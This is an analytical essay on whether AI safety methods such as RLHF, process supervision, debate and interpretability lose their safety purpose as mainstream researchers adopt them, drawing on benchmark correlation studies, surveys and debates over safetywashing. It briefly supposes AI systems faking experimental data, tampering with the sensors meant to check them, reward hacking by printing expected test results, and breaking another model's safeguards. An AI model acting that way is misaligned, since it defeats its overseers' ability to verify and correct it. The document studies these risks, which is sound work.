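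In the results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| Long-text questions used in oversight research | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Matching human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Expert science questions used in oversight research | GPQA | 0.78 |
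| Matching human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
| Avoiding social bias | Three benchmarks | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | Three kinds of attack | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Behaving ethically in text adventures | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.88 to −0.81 |

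Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. A company could raise its score on any of these by training a bigger model and advertise the result as safety progress. Scores for matching human preferences also rose with training compute, with a correlation of 0.80 for MT-Bench. This fits the history of preference optimization, in which researchers called a method "alignment" and evaluated it on general chat quality.

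Small choices in how to measure a property can greatly change the result. One example is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Suppose one model always claims 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while another always claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the more accurate model looks better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 0.20.

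The results for oversight are less damaging than they look. GPQA and QuALITY are sets of hard questions, so a stronger model naturally answers more of them correctly. An oversight researcher would use the same questions to measure how much a debate or an assistant helps a weaker judge, as Irving and colleagues did with pictures of digits. That improvement could be independent of a model's raw score, and Ren and colleagues did not measure it. Their criticism does apply to people who report only the raw score. Ren and colleagues observe that the term "scalable oversight" was increasingly used for process-based feedback and better mathematics results, as happened with process supervision and weak-to-strong training.

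They also suggest several reasons why work gets labeled as safety research when it shouldn't be, though they did not measure how common each one is. Research by a safety team or a famous safety researcher tends to count as safety research by default, even if the same paper with other authors would look like ordinary capabilities work. Companies also have a reason to use the label because they want to appear responsible, and grant applicants do because they want to please funders.

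### Whether safety that comes with capability still matters

A chatbot that gives fewer false answers about medicines will hurt fewer people, whether its developer improved it through safety research or by buying more processors. On this view, a high correlation with capability is desirable.

Ren and colleagues mostly accept this. They argue that the few people who work on safety can do more good on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, because ordinary developers will take care of the problems that shrink. Greater capability doesn't make a model safer overall, because a model that answers medical questions more accurately also contains more information about biological weapons.

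A reader commenting on *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's post about the paper, pointed out a weakness in the argument. More capable models tend to be newer, and newer models have usually had more safety training, so the correlation may reflect that training. One of the paper's authors agreed that correlations depend on which models a study includes, but called them a practical starting point for finding out which problems will persist.

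This makes the results harder to use as evidence of lost motivation. Suppose safety researchers develop a method that makes models more truthful, and every leading company adopts it. The most capable models will then also be the most truthful, so truthfulness will correlate with capability because the safety method succeeded. The post describes this as the ideal, with training methods that tie as many safety properties to capability as possible. One would therefore expect a high correlation from either safetywashing or successful absorption.

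Advocates of alignment research also reply that a system can become more competent in new conditions without keeping the goal its designers intended, as in CoinRun. The paper lists this among the arguments it calls dubious. Ren and colleagues answer that if such failures persist in capable models, the usual alignment benchmarks are not detecting them. That is a fair criticism of the benchmarks, but it is no reason to stop studying the failures. The paper goes further and calls alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research, but correlations among existing tests are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

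### Newer tests of the benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, came closest to repeating the study, using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They asked whether tests of the same property agree with one another and differ from tests of other properties. Scores on tests of bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, although the correlation with capability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

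BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ correlates more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues report that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies publish with a new model.

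Scores on refusal tests did not follow general capability in the same way. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. Benchmarks that use an AI judge ranked models similarly even when they were meant to measure different things, so some agreement between safety tests may come from the judge.

A negative result also needs care, because correlations from a handful of models are unstable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Across their first nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly identified had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. With 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. They also found that a program that always answers "unsafe" would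 get 0.690 on R-Judge's main score, higher than five real models that could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some degree.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models turn to dangerous behaviour, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on users' votes. Ren and colleagues had listed the same ratings as a benchmark of alignment.

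Safety benchmarks that are independent of capability don't necessarily measure the same thing. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused the data from "Safetywashing" and found that many of these benchmarks barely correlate with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests. Weak measurement is also a problem for AI benchmarks in general. Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what matters*, reviewed 445 AI benchmarks from leading conferences and judged that very few offered a rigorous evaluation.

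### What machine learning researchers know and believe

Benchmarks and abstracts don't show whether the people who adopt a method know why others developed it. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked AI researchers and engineers how well they knew several terms from safety research and from ordinary machine learning. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, and about 9% worked on AI safety.

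| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| Markov random fields | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43% |

Instrumental convergence is the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. It is a basic idea in arguments about catastrophic AI, but almost two-thirds of the respondents had never heard of it or knew little more than its name. However, more than 40% also reported little or no knowledge of empirical risk minimization, a standard idea in the theory of machine learning. People in a large field don't know all of its vocabulary, and some may recognise an idea without knowing its technical name.

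The result for scalable oversight is the most relevant to absorption. A researcher who has never heard of the problem can still use debate to raise a test score, or process rewards to improve a model's mathematics, without ever having considered the safety question. If Field's respondents are at all typical, this may be the most common position among adopters.

Despite this unfamiliarity, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. But 43% thought that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. Because 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have thought both that researchers should be concerned about these risks and that people generally overstate them.

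The least concerned respondents also knew the fewest safety terms. Field suggests explaining the concepts better, but the survey can't show that learning them would change anyone's mind, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The response rate was 10%, and those who answered may have been unusually interested in the subject. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was also a fellow.

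Larger surveys cover researchers' forecasts more than their knowledge. Field describes one by AI Impacts, a research project that surveys thousands of authors from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI above 10%. The median respondent expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, and the release of ChatGPT noticeably changed such expectations. Field warns that results only a few years old may no longer hold, and the 2061 forecast looks especially outdated given the progress since then.

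In another project that Field cites, Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers in early 2022 and found that they preferred texts about risk that were technical, not very philosophical, and written by other machine learning researchers. Authors who want to reach such readers have a reason to leave their larger worries out of their abstracts, where Silva and Oduro looked for them.

### The comparison that is missing

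None of these studies follows the papers on one method from before its adoption to after it. Silva and Oduro follow topics over time, but a topic such as alignment training combines many methods, and their yearly totals mix early researchers with newcomers. Smart and colleagues started with particular methods by collecting papers that cited early work on human feedback, but they examined how authors define values and did not trace changes in motive.

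Researchers could test this directly by collecting every paper that builds on the 2017 experiment with human preferences and sorting them by year and research group. For each paper, they would record its stated purpose, whether people still judged the model's behaviour, and whether the evaluation tested anything besides average performance. They would need the full texts, since authors often discuss their motives in the introduction or limitations section.

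Following the same research groups over time would matter most. Suppose 80% of the papers on a method mentioned safety in its first year and 20% did five years later. If the original groups mention it as often as before, the fall comes from newcomers with other purposes. If they mention it less, they may have lost interest in safety or stopped explaining something their readers already knew. Interviews could help distinguish these two explanations, preferably while the researchers still remember what they originally intended.

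## What the cases share, and whether reframing was worth it

The seven cases began with different questions about harm, and adopters changed different things.

| Case | Original safety question | What adopters changed | What adopters mostly measure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | How can people supervise AI when they cannot tell whether its work is good? | A first step towards harder supervision became a way to finish a product | Which answers people prefer | Kept by Christiano and by researchers who study misled judges; narrowed in product work |
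| Preference optimization | The same question, inherited from RLHF | No separate reward model; often a fixed dataset and AI judges | Chat quality and reasoning scores | Never held by most adopters, as far as their papers show |
| Process supervision | Can training reward only reasoning that people endorse? | A step's chance of leading to the right answer replaced human approval | Right final answers | Apparently never held by the team that automated the labels; kept in work on MONA |
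| Debate and weak-to-strong training | Can a weaker judge or teacher get reliable work from a stronger system? | Debaters became cooperating copies with no judge; some students learned only from solutions with known right answers | Accuracy | Never held in multi-agent debate; narrowed in some weak-to-strong papers; kept by originators of both |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Does a model have aims or knowledge that its behaviour hides? | Any study of a model's internals could now count | Effects of changing a component; success at practical tasks | Never held by many language researchers; kept by teams that audit models |
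| Generalization | Has a failing system lost its skill, or is it pursuing the wrong goal? | Little, since much of the research is older than the question | Accuracy on unfamiliar data | Never held by most; kept by a small group, and more widely asked since 2025 |
| Reward hacking | Will a better optimizer exploit flaws in its score in dangerous ways? | The problem became how far to train against an imperfect score | Distance from the original model, and later rates of cheating | Narrowed, then widened again |

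No row has "dropped" in the last column, because the published record mostly documents newcomers and rarely shows whether a group stopped asking the original question. In most rows, the people who first asked it kept asking it, while a larger number of newcomers had other purposes.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for the loss of safety motivation is that a method works whether or not its users ask the safety question that motivated it. DPO fits this explanation well, since a programmer can run it correctly without having heard of scalable oversight. Multi-agent debate does not fit, because its users built a different method that shares little with the 2018 debate proposal except the name.

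The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described similar cooperation in a 1989 study of a zoology museum in Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum's director wanted evidence about evolution, amateur collectors wanted to preserve California's wildlife, and trappers wanted money. They shared specimens, maps and standard forms. Star and Griesemer called these boundary objects, meaning things that all the groups recognise but each can use in its own way. The director needed the trappers to record where and when they caught an animal, and the standard procedure required this whether or not they cared about his theory.

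Preference data and step labels are boundary objects in this sense, which helps to explain why some safety features survived adoption better than others. OpenAI's procedure for labelling steps required a person to judge each one, so anyone who trained on those labels was using human judgements of reasoning, whatever they wanted the model for. Math-Shepherd's procedure required only a known final answer and never collected the information that safety researchers wanted.

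That case also fits another explanation, that a convenient score replaces the original question. Counting how many of eight attempts reach the right number is much easier than deciding whether a person would endorse a step. Generalization research does not fit this explanation, because the score came first and there was no earlier question to replace.

A third possibility is that the safety motivation behind a method fades once the method becomes profitable. RLHF is the obvious example, since customers were willing to pay for a model that followed instructions. Interpretability fits this explanation badly, because the label "mechanistic" spread among language researchers through grants, curiosity and students' enthusiasm, with little revenue from products. Commercial pressure can also support safety research, since a company that expects to lose customers over a fault may fund work it would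 otherwise neglect.

The last explanation is that researchers keep studying a question when the failures it concerns are visible and costly. Reward hacking fits this explanation because paying customers notice it, but weak-to-strong research does not. OpenAI and later Anthropic funded experiments on supervising models whose work no person could follow, although no customer had complained about such a model.

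The explanations are compatible because they apply at different stages. Researchers can use a method without asking the safety question behind it, so the method can spread without the question. Money and convenient scores influence what newcomers want from the method, and expensive failures can bring part of the question back. But all seven cases concern methods or problems that became popular, and a fair test would also need safety ideas that mainstream researchers ignored. Agent foundations, still a tiny topic at the major conferences, may be one. If its researchers have kept their original question mainly because few others wanted to join them, then losing the question may be part of growth, whatever the method.

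### The argument for recruiting the mainstream

Some safety researchers thought reframing was worth this loss. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had restated the worry as an ordinary engineering problem. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) went further by dividing the subject into four areas that a machine learning researcher could start on at once. Robustness means withstanding unusual events and attacks, monitoring means detecting hazards, alignment means steering a system, and systemic safety means reducing hazards in the way people deploy it. Two of the paper's four authors had also worked on *Concrete Problems*.

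They argued that the work could not wait. According to a defence report they cited, about 75% of the decisions most important to a system's safety come early in its development. The Internet's designers gave little thought to security, and decades of patches have not fully made up for it. Safety methods also need time to reveal their faults. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians accepted a proof of the four colour theorem for years before someone found a flaw in it. The field also could not rely on competing companies for safety, since Boeing had taken shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep up with a rival, and 346 people died in two crashes.

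The paper does include the question of which goal a system has learned, but presents it as a much more ordinary problem. Under robustness, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest studying "competent errors", such as those of a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. A reader could work on such errors for years without connecting them to the question of learned goals.

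Dan Hendrycks and a colleague later wrote, in the fifth post of their series *Pragmatic AI Safety* (2022), that the paper did not fully discuss existential risk because much of its academic audience would not have been receptive. The post then covers many of the same areas and gives that risk as the reason to work on them. This is unusually direct evidence that a mainstream paper can deliberately leave out its authors' main motive.

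Hendrycks mainly wanted more people working on safety. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, he argued that desirable properties come from many small improvements, more than a few "card-carrying x-risk researchers with the purest intentions" could produce ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). He thought the safety community would fail to grow if it sneered at people whose work helped with both present and future problems. *Pragmatic AI Safety* also praised how machine learning researchers break a distant goal into small empirical problems, measure progress objectively and have to convince anonymous reviewers.

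Some evidence suggests that the audience preferred this approach. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked roughly 28 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers liked a technical series by Steinhardt best and a talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI least. In written comments, they complained about speculation and asked for empirical evidence. The study was a small pilot, and the gap between the top two readings could easily have been due to chance. It also measured how much people liked and agreed with a text, not whether they later worked on the problem it described. One reader worried that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to topics that matter less for survival. Another objected that the study seemed to assume the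 arguments were correct and question only their presentation.

Hendrycks and his co-authors saw the danger that recruits would improve models in general and call it safety. *Pragmatic AI Safety* says that safety research which advances capabilities should not be handed to a large community. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), published five months before ChatGPT came out, calls such side effects "capabilities externalities" and gives learning from human preferences as an example. It argues that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences about tasks can amount to making a model more intelligent, even if researchers call those preferences "human values". It suggests modelling more lasting values instead, such as friendship and knowledge.

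*Pragmatic AI Safety* supported recruiting mainstream researchers on the condition that they measure their effects on both safety and capabilities. Its example was anomaly detection, in which software has to notice that an image is unlike anything in its training data. Better image classifiers also tend to be better detectors. *Pragmatic AI Safety* estimated from this trend that even a classifier with perfect accuracy would reach only about 88% on a standard measure of detection, on which 50% is chance. So only a researcher who beats the trend has added something that ordinary progress would not have. Reframing looks much more defensible if researchers meet this condition, but in many of the cases they measured only capabilities.

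### Lost meanings, easy problems and products

In *Safetywashing* (July 2022), Adam Scholl compared the alignment field with environmentalism. The oil company Chevron spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve it owned in southern California, but many millions on advertisements featuring it. Scholl expected that as money and attention flowed into alignment, more people would have an incentive to present their projects as safer than they were. His example was a start-up that trained models to use every piece of software on the web and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". He understood the company's reasoning to be that the work helped with alignment because it involved collecting feedback about people's preferences.

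People who took up the word "safetywashing" described the harm in more detail. Terms stop meaning anything definite, sincere people join or fund projects that make matters worse, and a company that gets credit for the label has less reason to do the safety work. Safetywashing can also mislead people about their own contribution. One reader had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy in the European Parliament. He later recognised that he had been looking for something that resembled a contribution, and that he had only a strained account of how it would lead to safe AI. He thought most people he spoke to in that field were making similar mistakes.

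Scholl conceded that greenwashing often does some good. He guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels have a mildly positive effect, whatever the hotels' reasons. A harder objection is that outsiders can measure a company's carbon emissions but have no agreed measure of AI safety. People can then use the accusation against anyone who prefers a different approach, including those who sincerely think that present harms matter more than extinction. Benchmark correlations like those Ren and colleagues calculated help a little, but they cannot show whose idea of safety is right.

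Scholl was concerned with how people present their work. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the problem lies in what they choose to work on, even when they are sincere. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on how to make a model reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another subject. Bob works on debate and soon has small results. He keeps going, and funders keep paying him because they can see progress on something but cannot easily tell whether it helps humanity survive.

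When this happens across a field, most researchers end up on tractable problems, even though no one has lied or lost interest in safety. Wentworth added that newcomers flinch from the hard part. Someone who works on hidden knowledge will eventually have to consider a system that tampers with the sensors used to check it, see no way to begin, and return to an easier version of the problem. He blamed recruitment through student clubs, and thought that progress required about the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist. He wanted people with that skill to form a community mostly separate from the existing one, which was nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks had asked for.

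Wentworth's account would explain a drift if there had been one, but he took the drift as given and referred readers elsewhere for the argument. Under his model, the easy problems may also be the right ones to work on. A critical reviewer of his post also argued this, saying that much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was sensible attention to what people can solve. The reviewer added that most work in any field is poor, while a few people do good work despite bad incentives. Another reviewer found the post insightful but thought that researchers could do excellent work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at one big problem.

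Jessica Dai, who does not share the usual fear of superintelligence, argued in *The Artificiality of Alignment* (2023) that financial incentives often turn alignment into "product development in disguise". RLHF suits product development very well, since companies were asking focus groups for feedback long before they had chatbots. Dai doubted that RLHF changed models much below the surface. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, they produced "Mei Ling" and "Mei Chen", both shy, studious and burdened by their parents' expectations. Training had taught the models to avoid slurs, but they still reproduced the stereotype. Smart and colleagues later quoted her argument about incentives.

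One reply is that the needs of products and the needs of safety overlap. No company wants its model to leak customers' personal details or to write code that just prints the expected test results, so companies have commercial reasons to fund some of the research that safety requires. Dai accepted that alignment methods might help with concrete harms and that a company might manage to serve both needs. She found it too convenient that the main research directions were so well suited to making better products. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the overlap does not show which need a given experiment served. Leike and colleagues, for instance, had wanted alignment methods to be economical for the sake of safety.

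A more recent post, *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, restates the complaint from the side of those who do fear superintelligence. It defines product alignment roughly as having AI do what people ask, and superintelligence alignment as building minds that would still be safe if they became far more capable than humans. Product alignment attracts more work because it is closer to what AI companies already know, gives quick feedback, earns money and is easier for funders to judge. The post estimates that only tens of people worldwide work on the central difficulties of superintelligence alignment, though that number is one person's guess.

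The post also proposes a demanding test, under which a model is not aligned in the original sense if someone can use it to write code that breaks another model's safeguards and puts that other model to work on dangerous research. A reader objected that researchers who study defences need such code, so no model could pass the test and still be useful for that work. Another pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse or redirect people when appropriate, which goes beyond obedience. Someone else suggested that the distinction that matters is whether people are good supervisors in the domain, which is close to Christiano's question from about 2015.

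Several readers regretted the word "alignment" because they thought it had made it easy to shift from preventing a catastrophe to tuning a product. One of them had tried to resist this shift but found it hopeless, given the incentives to water the term down, and suspected that the older term, "friendly" AI, would have fared no better. If so, the critics of reframing may overestimate how much the choice of words mattered.

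### What the two sides disagree about

Some of this dispute is about whether safety accumulates. Hendrycks and Mazeika count reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability $p$ has

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

nines, so 99% gives two and 99.9% gives three. On the simple assumption that permanent catastrophes strike at random at a constant rate, each extra nine cuts the rate to a tenth and makes the expected wait ten times longer. If safety works like this, a thousand researchers who each remove a small fault are worth having, and it hardly matters why they came.

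The opposing view is that a system more capable than its makers differs from a bridge or an aircraft. It may recognize an experiment and fake the data, and if a theory about it is wrong, nobody may survive to run another test. Small improvements on present models could then add up to very little. Hendrycks and Mazeika agree that even one existential catastrophe would be unacceptable, but conclude that every additional nine of reliability is valuable. Neither side can prove its case because the models in question do not exist yet.

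Many mainstream researchers did take up safety work. Silva and Oduro found that the number of safety papers grew many times over between 2020 and 2025, mostly in a few topics. Hendrycks could cite this growth as a success, though Wentworth could cite the choice of topics as evidence of a drift towards easy problems. Nobody knows how much of the growth came from reframing, since ChatGPT appeared in the middle of the period and would have attracted many of these researchers anyway.

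### Motive, benefit and harm

People arguing about absorption often conflate three claims: that adopters lack a safety motive, that their work does not reduce risk, and that it increases risk. The evidence in the seven cases mostly concerns the first claim.

People can reduce a risk they have never thought about. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general data. Researchers developed it mainly to improve capabilities, but it also made models more robust and better at recognising unfamiliar inputs. Earlier adopters had removed a direct check on reasoning steps, and the Qwen team at Alibaba restored it without making any argument about dangerous AI.

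Research done without a safety motive isn't necessarily harmful, either. *Pragmatic AI Safety* observes that almost no paper on defending models against adversarial attacks has improved the models' ordinary accuracy. Someone who does that research to get a doctorate, and thinks talk of extinction is absurd, is unlikely to be speeding up the arrival of dangerous systems, and at worst the work is useless. People with good motives can also do harm. If Oliver Habryka is right about how RLHF affected investment in AI, people who were trying to reduce the danger increased it.

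Work can also reduce one part of a risk while increasing the total. Hendrycks and Mazeika use a rough formula from safety engineering:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}$$

They intend the multiplication signs only to show that the factors interact, but it helps to work through an example literally. Suppose that a training method halves how often a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and also makes it so pleasant that three times as many people consult it. The number of dangerous answers rises by half, since $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$. Whether the method did harm depends on what the new users would have done otherwise, because it protected them if they would have asked a worse chatbot.

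Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Interviews and full papers are evidence about motive. Finding out whether a method reduces risk requires testing it on the failure it was meant to prevent, as Wen and colleagues did with human judges. Whether it increases risk depends on what would have happened without it, so estimates of RLHF's effect on the pace of AI development remain guesses.

Motive still matters because it helps predict what people will do when the safer method stops being the more profitable one. A developer who used process supervision only to raise mathematics scores had no reason to keep checking each step once rewards for final answers proved more practical. The same was true of the penalty for drifting from the original model. People who wanted these features for safety would at least have had to consider what they would lose by dropping them.

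### Questionnaires, clearer terms and better tests

Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety papers include an "X-Risk Sheet", a questionnaire about how the research bears on existential risk. They also wanted researchers to report measurements of both the safety property and general capability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images. They did not demand that every paper prevent a specific disaster, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes, including competitive pressure and a poor safety culture, and a paper might usefully address one of those.

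Hendrycks recommended the sheets in a comment on Scholl's post and said his group now included them in its own papers. The first person to reply compared them to the ethics forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. This commenter had looked at the sheet in a new paper on forecasting, where the claimed benefit was that better forecasts would help political leaders cope with the turbulence AI creates. He had spent about two years building a forecasting platform himself and had left because he decided it did not matter much for alignment. He thought researchers could claim that almost any paper helped at that level of abstraction. He feared that the sheets would produce more safetywashing by pressing people to talk about safety when they had nothing to say.

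A colleague of Hendrycks answered that the forecasting researchers would otherwise have made the same claim to funders in private, where nobody could criticise it. A written claim is the same for every audience, and people can criticise it, as the commenter had just done. The colleague wanted sheets only from researchers who say their work is about safety or seek safety funding, and would have been uneasy about requiring them at every conference. The vague "broader impact" statements in conference papers suggest that this caution was wise.

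There is little evidence that the idea spread far. A 2022 NeurIPS workshop on machine learning safety set aside $50,000 in prizes for papers that adequately explained their relation to existential risk, which gave researchers a reason to write these explanations. A useful follow-up would check whether papers with sheets tested different things from similar papers without them.

Clearer vocabulary would have fewer drawbacks. Andrew Critch suggested saying "existential safety" when that is the subject, so that readers know whether "safety" means preventing extinction or preventing bad language. Another proposal distinguishes "local" alignment, which holds in conditions that developers have tested, from "asymptotic" alignment, in which confidence in the system grows as it does more work. Such terms help readers who already want to know the difference, but they will probably lose their precise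 meanings too if using them brings money or prestige.

Outside certification has a similar weakness. In fair trade, the involvement of large companies seems to have weakened existing standards and led to more labels with lax requirements. The same could happen with AI, because any certification scheme would have to include the companies that build it. They have the models and much of the expertise.

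One possible remedy that does not depend on anyone's motives is to build a safety measurement into a standard benchmark. The director of the Berkeley museum got his data in a similar way, because the standard procedure required them. If the usual test for step-level reward models counted how often they miss a faulty step behind a right answer, as the Qwen team recommended, researchers who wanted only a good result would still have to measure something that safety researchers care about. People could learn to game that test too. But it would reach researchers whom a questionnaire would miss, including the Math-Shepherd team, who never said their work was about safety and so would have had no reason to fill one in.
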